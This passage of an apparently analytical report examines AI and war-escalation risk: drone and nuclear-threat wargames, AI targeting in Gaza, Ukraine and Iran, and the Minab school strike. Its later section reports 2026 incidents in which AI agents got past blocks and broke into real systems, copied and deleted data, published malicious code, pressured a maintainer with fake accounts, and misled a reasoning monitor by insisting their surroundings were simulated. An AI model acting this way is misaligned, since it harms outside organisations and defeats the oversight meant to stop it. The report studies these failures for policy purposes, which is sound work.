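Calmer responses to individual incidents may not reduce the number of wars, because drones can also make incidents more frequent. Governments send drones where they would not risk a pilot, and in another of his wargames, Lin-Greenberg found that players were also more willing to shoot at a rival's drones. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, a university article about his later book, also describes more frequent use and weaker retaliation. If drones made shootdowns five times as common and each one a fifth as likely to lead to strikes, the number of strikes would stay the same.

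Remote pilots flew the drones in these games. The result probably also applies to autonomous drones that an enemy destroys, since the owner loses only a machine. It does not cover an autonomous drone that attacks by mistake and kills someone. The other side has then lost a person, and all three teams recommended strikes after that kind of loss.

### When machines set the pace

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame set in a future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All of them had AI and autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

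Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone much caring. In the game, the fighting grew until people died, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature". This fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that people respond very differently to losing machines and losing lives. It also suggests that the restraint lasts only while the machines fight each other.

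Players in the RAND game also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. This is risky because a rival that can see a ship move closer may not be able to see a change in the ship's software. Giving the machines more autonomy also leaves people less time to stop them.

RAND suggests that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. One reason, based on Lin-Greenberg's results, is that an attacker who expects a mild response to the loss of a drone has less to fear. A government that replaces its crews with machines might then face less pressure to retaliate but be attacked more often.

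The RAND study was an exploratory game with imaginary weapons, and the machines' speed and aggression depended on the assumptions of the people running it. The study is therefore better evidence about how people cope with fast machines than about what real machines would do.

Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a later game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. American and Chinese drones, uncrewed ships and small submarines met in a simulated crisis in the South China Sea. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for such vehicles even if China refused. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, argued that the United States would give up little by adopting the rules, because it would probably program its vehicles that way anyway. The game did not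 test whether the rules would prevent a clash, so the players' conclusion is informed opinion rather than an experimental result.

### A threat that a computer would carry out

Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" works only if the opponent believes it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat easier to believe. The researchers surveyed 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 more in 2024, and 117 members of the UK Parliament later that year.

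In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. Everyone first read a vague version of the warning. Members of the public then read one of two explicit nuclear threats, while the members of Parliament read both in random order. President Vladimir Putin would decide whether to launch in one version, while in the other an AI system would automatically launch at least one nuclear weapon if it detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that the order was real.

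The table compares the automated threat with the one that left the decision to Putin.

| Measure | Public, 2023 survey | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | About 12 percentage points higher | No clear difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | About 13 points higher | No clear difference |

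The 2023 survey stated outright that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later surveys. The public still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in support for defying it was no longer statistically significant.

The politicians thought the automated threat no more likely than a human-controlled one to lead to nuclear use, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. The politicians may also have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down before a machine.

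The gain from automating nuclear threats looks small, though these results could tempt a government to try it. The politicians' average opposition to defying Russia rose only from 2.8 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale. Many of them would apparently still have supported an attack on Russian forces, and the computer would then have launched. A real leader would also have to convince an opponent that the automatic system existed and was switched on, an obstacle the scenario removed.

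People answered this survey individually, without advisers, allies or the fear of a real war, so their answers are weak evidence about what a cabinet would decide. The answers are more useful for comparing the two threats, because the rest of the scenario was the same.

### People and language models in the same crisis

Researchers can also check simulations in which models play every leader by comparing the models with human players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared national security experts with language models in a two-move crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest.

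How aggressive the models were depended on the instructions, including whether the researchers had a model write out a discussion among team members or state the team's decision directly. The written discussions contained little real exchange between the players, and the models could not reproduce the effects of the players' backgrounds and personal preferences. A military that used such models to predict an opponent's decision could get a different forecast by changing the format of the request.

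Human players sometimes choose nuclear weapons in wargames. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a series of wargames by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) in which officers, officials and academics could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command network. Many did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack. A model that sometimes chooses nuclear weapons is therefore not necessarily more aggressive than experts, and only a direct comparison in the same game can show whether it is.

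#### An AI plays Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game run by the National Security Institute at George Mason University in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia. In the game, the crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in waters near Svalbard where Norway has exclusive economic rights.

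The AI kept up pressure for five turns without entering open conflict. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic oil. It also released staged video of the boarding and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. In response, some players on the NATO side wanted to press on and others urged restraint.

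The speed of the AI's replies also kept the players under pressure. Some felt that it escalated whatever NATO did. They found it difficult to work out its aims, partly because its explanations described what a move achieved but not why it had chosen that move over others. In a real crisis, a government that cannot tell what would satisfy its opponent will struggle to offer a way out.

A review by four outside specialists on Russia found the AI playing Russia more logical and measured than the real Kremlin. It never made a nuclear threat, for example. This restraint is weak evidence of how such a system would behave in other conditions. The AI's instructions included a penalty for escalation, whereas the rules of Payne's nuclear game rewarded the more forceful side with territory. This was also a single game, with no human team playing Russia for comparison.

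The game also included a small test of human supervision. A gamemaster checked each of the AI's moves for obvious errors before the players received it. The AI nevertheless offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. It also justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform by citing a maritime safety treaty that does not provide for such zones. The gamemaster let this through, and the Latvian attaché caught it during play.

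## AI targeting and autonomous drones in recent wars

In the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, headquarters have had to approve hundreds of targets in a day, and pilots have had to operate drones that were about to lose their signal. No experiment can reproduce these conditions, but the evidence from the wars is messier than experimental data because most of it comes from anonymous officers and from governments and companies defending their own conduct.

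### Gaza: twenty seconds for a name

In the war that began in October 2023, Israel's military used at least two systems to help choose targets in Gaza. Gospel proposed buildings and other structures, and Lavender marked people as suspected militants. Much of what is publicly known about them comes from two investigations by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call.

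The first, *A Mass Assassination Factory* (2023), quoted Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, as saying that analysts used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the fighting of May 2021, he said, the new system produced 100 in a single day.

*Lavender* (2024) drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender program used surveillance data to score nearly every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At one point it marked as many as 37,000 people as likely militants. The military approved wide use of the lists after officers checked a sample by hand and found that about 90% of the names were right. If that rate held, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked.

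Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. That check could catch a woman Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man it had wrongly marked because of his phone or relatives.

One officer described handling dozens of names a day. At 20 seconds each, 50 names take about 17 minutes, so the number of names does not fully explain why the checks were so short. The officer may have had plenty of other work, but the military seems not to have expected longer checks to be worth the time.

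The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the definitions in international law. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a military can require an independent examination while its staff, under pressure, do something much quicker. Records of how long analysts spent on each target would settle the matter, but the military has not published them.

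### Ukraine: finishing an attack without a signal

Small attack drones in Ukraine usually carry a camera, and a pilot several kilometres away steers by the live picture. Both armies jam the radio link. Even without jamming, the pilot often loses the signal near the end of the attack, because the drone drops behind trees or a hill. Engineers on both sides have therefore added software for the last part of the flight. It generally works like this:

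1. The pilot flies to the area, finds a vehicle or a position on the screen, and marks it.
2. A small computer on the drone stores the target's appearance and searches for the same pattern in each new frame of video.
3. The software steers to keep the target in the centre of the picture, correcting for wind and for the target's own movement.
4. If the link fails, the drone continues until it hits something.

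A person has selected the target, so a drone like this is not an autonomous weapon system by the usual definition and is closer to a fire-and-forget missile. After the link fails, the pilot cannot call it off, even if soldiers come out with their hands up, and the software may switch to a similar object that passes in front of the first one. This period is short, though, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds.

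Neither army publishes how many of its drones can do this, so we don't know how common the technique was by late 2026. Figures from 2025 suggest that it was rare then. In July of that year the drone software company Auterion announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, so those kits would have equipped fewer than one in a hundred. Other companies sold similar equipment, so the real share was higher by an unknown amount.

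Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in June 2025 on a Russian drone, the V2U, which carried a powerful Nvidia computer and could allegedly search for and select targets by itself. That would make it an autonomous weapon system. But it is much easier to tell from wreckage what a drone carried than how its crews used it, and Ukrainian intelligence has reasons to emphasize a Russian threat.

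Camouflage is still a practical problem for full automation. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Jamming also does not always push an army towards autonomy. Some units have avoided it much more simply, with drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them so that the pilot keeps control all the way to the target, although the cable limits range and can snag.

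### Iran: a thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the region, called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

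Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to sort through drone video. The data company Palantir now builds it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that it now combines radar signals, satellite and drone pictures and intercepted communications into one map. It can list possible targets, rank them, propose which unit should attack with which weapon, and draw up a new list after the damage reports come in. A Pentagon official said that it replaced eight or nine separate systems, and that an officer could go from a target to an attack plan by clicking on a screen.

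Maven is a decision-support system, and Pentagon policy still required a person to select every target. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the usual process. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places that nobody may strike, such as schools. A specialist matches targets with weapons, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders for individual units. Maven shortens several of these steps. Cooper said that AI let planners do hours or days of work in seconds.

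The time saved is useful only if the output is good, and the public figures on its quality are old and not encouraging. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven's accuracy in identifying objects was roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Palantir may well have improved the system since then. The figures also cover only object recognition in images, so they have little bearing on a building that people had put on a list years before.

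#### What Claude did

Maven also included Anthropic's language model, Claude, and accounts of what it did conflict. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One argues that Claude was an add-on, because Maven's main parts are older than any language model, and that it helped other programs work together but did not recommend targets itself. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that Claude did not draw up target lists (*Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*).

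These accounts may partly describe the same thing from different perspectives. If a program proposes a target and Claude summarises the documents about it, the officer's opinion of the target may depend on the summary, even though Claude did not choose the target. A summary that leaves out one old report could matter as much as a bad recommendation.

Anthropic apparently cannot settle the question. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He also said that a human makes the final decision and that he thought the military had followed this principle. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that the two statements are hard to reconcile. The principle is also weak, because a commander who approves a wrong target after a glance still satisfies it.

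By then the Pentagon had barred Anthropic in a dispute over the company's limits on Claude's use. Klare reported in May that the Pentagon had recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to take over Anthropic's role.

### How long a person had for each target

The American pace of 1,000 targets a day averages one every 86 seconds. The time available to review each target could be longer, depending on how many people share the work. The pace is therefore not directly comparable with the Israeli figure from Gaza, where officers reported that one person spent 20 seconds on each name.

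If *n* people review targets at the same moment, around the clock, and each target needs *k* of them, the time for each target is

86.4 × *n* ÷ *k* seconds.

| People reviewing at once | One reviewer per target | Two reviewers per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 50 | 1 hour 12 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes |

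Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or one day's work for about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. That is not a large staff for a command that can strike 1,000 targets in a day. If it reviewed targets only briefly at that pace, this would therefore be mostly a choice about staffing and priorities, at least for targets that planners know about in advance.

Most of the first day's targets were probably known in advance. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, keeps a target list compiled over decades, and that reviewers normally recheck the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Spreading the work over 48 hours would double every time in the table.

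The pace also dropped. Klare quotes a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in 38 days, which is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. The slower average did not necessarily make review safer, because the later targets were more likely to be new. A missile launcher that has just come out of a tunnel may be gone in ten minutes, and adding reviewers does not extend that time. Albergotti notes that the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets like these.

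The military has not published how many people reviewed the targets, how long they spent on each one, or how often they rejected one. Nor has it published how many of the 13,000 targets came from Maven rather than the older lists. It may not have some of this information. After American strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a spokesperson told Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Without a record of which strikes used AI, nobody can measure how often those strikes go wrong.

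### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts differ, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. The school was on the same block as Revolutionary Guards navy buildings, which were a real military target.

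Journalists have reconstructed the error from officials who spoke anonymously:

- The building had belonged to the naval base. Between 2013 and 2016 someone fenced it off, and it became a school.
- In 2019 an American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that the tool had no connection to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s, and staff still update much of it by hand.
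- Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the entry.
- Central Command worked out the coordinates for the strike from this outdated information, which came from the Defense Intelligence Agency.
- Warnings in the databases showed that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war, according to sources quoted by Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

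Target vetting, an optional step in American doctrine that checks the intelligence behind a target, was at least one more chance to stop the strike. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether anyone did it for the school.

#### Whether AI was to blame

In March, officials at first told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built the target list. Albergotti adds that a computer might have done better. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

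The later account is more critical of the software. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the review found a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on Palantir's system. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists the other causes as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site and compressed timelines. *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (IBTimes UK, 2026) adds that the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

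These accounts do not describe a malfunction, because a program that accurately displays an incorrect entry is working as designed. Nobody has reported that Maven generated a false target or misidentified it in an image.

But staff can rely too heavily on a program that works correctly. People had made the mistake years earlier, and it did no harm until a fast process led from the database entry to a missile strike and the staff involved trusted what was on the screen. A reviewer at Central Command who saw only the database entry had nothing to check it against, whereas participants in the automation-bias experiments could compare the machine's answer with a picture of the aircraft.

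More time would not necessarily have saved the school, since the wrong entry had gone uncorrected for years without any time pressure. A second reviewer who read the same entry might not have caught the error either. The reviewers needed to check the entry against a different source, such as a recent satellite picture or a public map. Some targeting experts want software to make this comparison automatically and send any discrepancies to a person. That would be a good use of AI, though commanders who ignored the existing warnings could also ignore the new ones.

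Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other hit misidentified people in 2021 and killed ten. Such mistakes can clearly happen without Maven. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that they often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that merely copies the existing process can produce the same errors faster.

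#### The inquiry

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike, even though Torpey reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school.

Cohen writes that the military finished the first two stages of its standard damage assessment within a week, and that they indicated American responsibility. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, a full intelligence review, usually done by the Defense Intelligence Agency. An officer from outside Central Command led a separate investigation and submitted a report in April, which Central Command held on to. A US official told CNN that this investigation replaced the third stage, and that the delay came from the need to look further into failures going back years. Other sources said both reviews could have gone ahead at the same time.

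Senator Kaine's office (2026) published a July 2026 letter asking why the school had stayed on the target list after an analyst's warning and what the status of the report was. President Donald Trump told Fox News that there might never be a conclusive report.

Cohen's sources said the secrecy also held back information that commanders still ordering strikes could have used, because Central Command had restricted what investigators learned from their interviews to a handful of officers.

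### Did AI cause a war or a step in one?

As far as the public record shows, none of these wars began because of a machine's warning or recommendation. Russia's government chose to invade Ukraine, Israel went to war in Gaza after Hamas attacked it on 7 October 2023, and Trump ordered the attack on Iran. The evidence that AI sped up targeting is strong, since the US military boasts of it. The evidence that people checked targets less carefully is fairly good for Gaza and Minab, but it rests mostly on anonymous officials. The idea that AI causes wars is so far only a plausible suspicion.

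Fast targeting may make leaders overconfident. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, and that the war in Iran surprised them. As in Fearon's model, such overconfidence could make war more likely even if no AI system recommends it.

The Iran war fits this idea in some ways. A month before it began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised American dominance through an "AI-first" strategy. By July Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. But this does not show that Trump would have decided differently without Maven, since governments have expected quick victories from air power for a century.

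The largest escalation of the first day was the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. O'Connor counts Khamenei among the targets struck with Maven's help, while The Decoder attributes his death to Israeli missiles. Software may have made the attack easier to carry out, but there is no sign that software proposed it, and killing a head of state is the kind of decision that leaders make themselves.

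Drones have also crossed borders, possibly by accident. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland called the incursion deliberate, while Belarus said that jamming had sent the drones off course. Nobody has shown that AI was involved. The incident killed no one and neither side escalated, which is consistent with the results of the wargames with lost drones.

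The error at Minab did not visibly widen the war, which was already at full intensity. A similar error could do much more damage elsewhere. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that the intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency and that the databases meant to catch such mistakes still listed the embassy at its old address. Crowds in China attacked American diplomatic buildings, and the Chinese government suspended military contacts with the United States.

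The 1999 error did not require AI, but such errors become more likely as the number of targets grows. Suppose that one target in 5,000 is a building whose destruction would draw another country into the war, and that the database does not show it. A campaign of 500 targets then has about a 10% chance of hitting at least one such building. A campaign of 13,000 targets has about a 93% chance, if reviewers are no better at catching the error than they were in 1999.

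## AI agents that broke into real computer systems

American weapons hit the school in Minab and the embassy in Belgrade because people had left outdated entries in databases. In 2026 several AI agents chose wrong targets themselves, though on computer networks. An agent is a program that uses a language model and tools such as a web browser to plan and carry out a task over many steps, usually without anyone approving each one. As far as the public record shows, none of these agents worked for a military, and many were being tested. They are still the closest real examples of the danger described earlier, that a system oversteps its task and another government mistakes the result for an attack.

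### The intrusions of 2026

In June, OpenAI researchers asked an internal model to look up public spending on medicines. In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model was repeatedly blocked, tried other ways to get the information, and got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It read non-public files and wrote data to the server. He said investigators had found no sign that it reached anyone's personal records.

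Accounts differ on whether this was a break-in. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the portal's own code sent visitors to an address that required no login. But in an email to the agency that runs the portal, which ABC News later obtained, OpenAI said that the model had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password, which goes well beyond opening a page that requires no login.

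Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four intrusions by Claude models during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
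- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic replayed the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on, so the stop may have been luck.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

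OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work, while taking a test of hacking ability. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports an intrusion that Meta has confirmed, and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports intrusions that Google has confirmed.

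Anthropic thinks that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet. A military could not use that safeguard for an agent whose job is to enter foreign networks. It would have to rely on clear limits and on a person or system that can stop the agent in time. Clear limits worked for some models. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that its target was real.

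### Espionage with a few human decisions

A state may already have used agents like these on purpose. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

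Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People intervened perhaps four to six times in each campaign, for example to approve moving from scouting to breaking in, or to decide which data to take. They could not have followed what happened in between, because Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that would let others check its account.

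Claude also made things up, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. This was a nuisance for the spies, but they could check a password by trying it. A government that used such an agent for intelligence in a crisis would find it much harder to check an invented report that a rival was preparing to attack.

Saving labour can also raise the risk of escalation. If the same staff can run ten times as many operations, and each is as likely as before to stray into a dangerous network, they will have ten times as many accidents.

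### Who notices, and when

An intrusion cannot cause a crisis until the victim finds it, and several of these stayed hidden for a long time. Documents that the Australian government released in November give unusually exact dates for the Medicare case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
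| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date, after a review of old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that officials had good procedures for malicious attacks but none designed to recognise an incident like this one. It recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, though EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no new duty.

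Such a long delay is bad for accountability but probably good for peace, because states are less likely to retaliate hastily for something that happened three months ago. The Hugging Face case is more worrying because the victim's side reacted first. According to the sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed the intrusion only well after it had been contained and someone had alerted the FBI. If the victim had been a rival state's defence ministry, its officials would have spent that time guessing who was behind the attack, while the only people who could explain it did not yet know about it.

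Automatic monitoring could shorten the gap. Anthropic tested several monitors on its own incidents and found that a new type, which blocks actions as they happen, caught them reliably. Another type, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

### Working out who did it

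A journalist at Albanese's press conference asked whether a state was behind the Medicare intrusion. The question was sensible because governments are used to intrusions by other governments. For the same reason, they would find it hard to believe that an intrusion was accidental, even if it was.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that states are behind 98 of every 100 intrusions into a country's defence networks and stray AI agents are behind the other 2. Investigators find that an intruder was noisy and took nothing useful, which is ten times as likely for a stray agent as for a state. This raises the odds of a stray agent from 2:98 to 20:98, which is still only a 17% chance. Careful investigators would therefore conclude that a state did it, even if the intruder was a stray agent.

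Identifying the model would not help much in working out who was behind an intrusion or whether it was deliberate. Claude, which an American company made, carried out both the 2025 espionage, apparently for China, and the accidental intrusions of 2026.

A confession backed by activity logs would be far more convincing than anything the victim could work out alone. But whoever confessed would still have to explain why the agent attacked, which Anthropic has found difficult. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases, which the company described as closer to operational failures, in which Claude mistook real targets for part of the simulation. By September, the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite strong evidence against it, and that it should not have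 relied on what Claude said it believed. Both explanations were apparently honest, but a hostile government that received one and then the other might well doubt both, particularly since a state that had ordered an intrusion could also blame a stray agent.

### When a company's act counts as a state's

The UN's International Law Commission set out the main rules in its Articles on State Responsibility (2001). Applied to AI agents, they work roughly like this:

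- If a private company's agent breaks into a foreign system and no government was involved, the act is not the state's.
- If the company was acting on a government's instructions, or under its direction or control, the act is the state's.
- If a government body runs the agent, the act is the state's even if the body exceeded its authority or broke its orders.
- If a government adopts a private act as its own afterwards, it becomes responsible for it.

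The International Court of Justice requires a high degree of control before it treats a group's acts as those of a state. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this alone did not make the rebels' abuses American acts. Selling models to the Pentagon would therefore not make every intrusion by OpenAI or Anthropic an act of the United States. Albanese seems to have seen the Medicare case the same way, since he complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the company later apologised.

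The public case that comes closest to state responsibility involved Britain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and that the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted. Britain would struggle to argue that this was purely a private matter, because a state body ran the test, but whether the conduct broke international law is a separate question.

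A state can also be at fault for failing to act. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The American government could hardly have known about or stopped an intrusion that OpenAI itself had not noticed. Britain and some other states doubt that this duty binds them in cyberspace.

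These rules would restrain a government that wants to respond lawfully, since a state that retaliates against the wrong country itself breaks the law. They offer less protection in a crisis, because China and Russia know that American AI companies work with the Pentagon, and their leaders may not believe that a company acted alone.

### What would count as an armed attack

Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Several governments have published their views on when a cyber operation would count as an armed attack.

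| Government or alliance | Position |
|---|---|
| United States (2012) | Self-defence may apply against any illegal use of force, with no higher threshold for an armed attack |
| Australia (2017) | Damage equivalent to a traditional armed attack, or an imminent threat of it |
| United Kingdom (2018) | Death and destruction on the scale of a conventional armed attack, such as from interference with a nuclear reactor |
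| France (2019) | Substantial loss of life, or considerable physical or economic damage |
| NATO (2021) | Several significant operations might together amount to an armed attack |

The Medicare intrusion and the four intrusions by Claude were all far below these thresholds. They exposed or deleted data but killed nobody and destroyed nothing physical.

Two of the positions leave more room for an accident to escalate. Under France's position, economic damage can be enough on its own, and an agent in a payment system could cause it without hurting anyone. NATO's position allows small incidents to be counted together, and agents can cause many of them. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but found or disclosed them only months later. A government that discovered several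 such intrusions at once might mistake the work of one badly supervised program for a deliberate campaign.

The law is unclear about whether an armed attack must be intentional. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice noted the lack of evidence that Iran had aimed a missile and particular mines specifically at the United States. This suggests that damage done by a stray AI agent might not count as an armed attack. But that would matter only if the victim accepted that the damage was an accident.

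### Why cyber operations have rarely led to fighting

The record of earlier cyber operations is reassuring. *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (Valeriano and Maness, 2014) found cyber conflict between only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states, and most of it was mild. Much more damaging operations have not led to war either. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage, by an American estimate. Western governments publicly blamed Russia, imposed sanctions and brought criminal charges. In 2022 Albania considered asking NATO for collective defence after Iranian hackers attacked its government services, but broke off diplomatic relations with Iran instead.

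Public opinion may be part of the reason. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, Kreps and Schneider (2019) found that Americans were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with the same effects. The wargame teams that had lost a drone rather than a crew showed similar restraint. Cyber operations are also often secret, so a government can ignore one without looking weak.

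NotPetya is the most useful precedent because it spread far beyond its apparent target and still did not start a war. None of the agent intrusions of 2026 led to a military response either, but their known victims were mostly companies, and the only government targeted in the best-documented cases is a close American ally. These intrusions provide little evidence of what China would do if it found an American AI agent in one of its military networks.

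The earlier record also reflects the attackers' restraint. State hackers usually know which systems would provoke a rival and can avoid them. An agent that follows a lead from one network to the next may not recognise that it has reached a system that carries nuclear warnings, where even spying can look like preparation for an attack. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a significant non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces or their command and warning systems.

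## AI in negotiation, mediation and ceasefire monitoring

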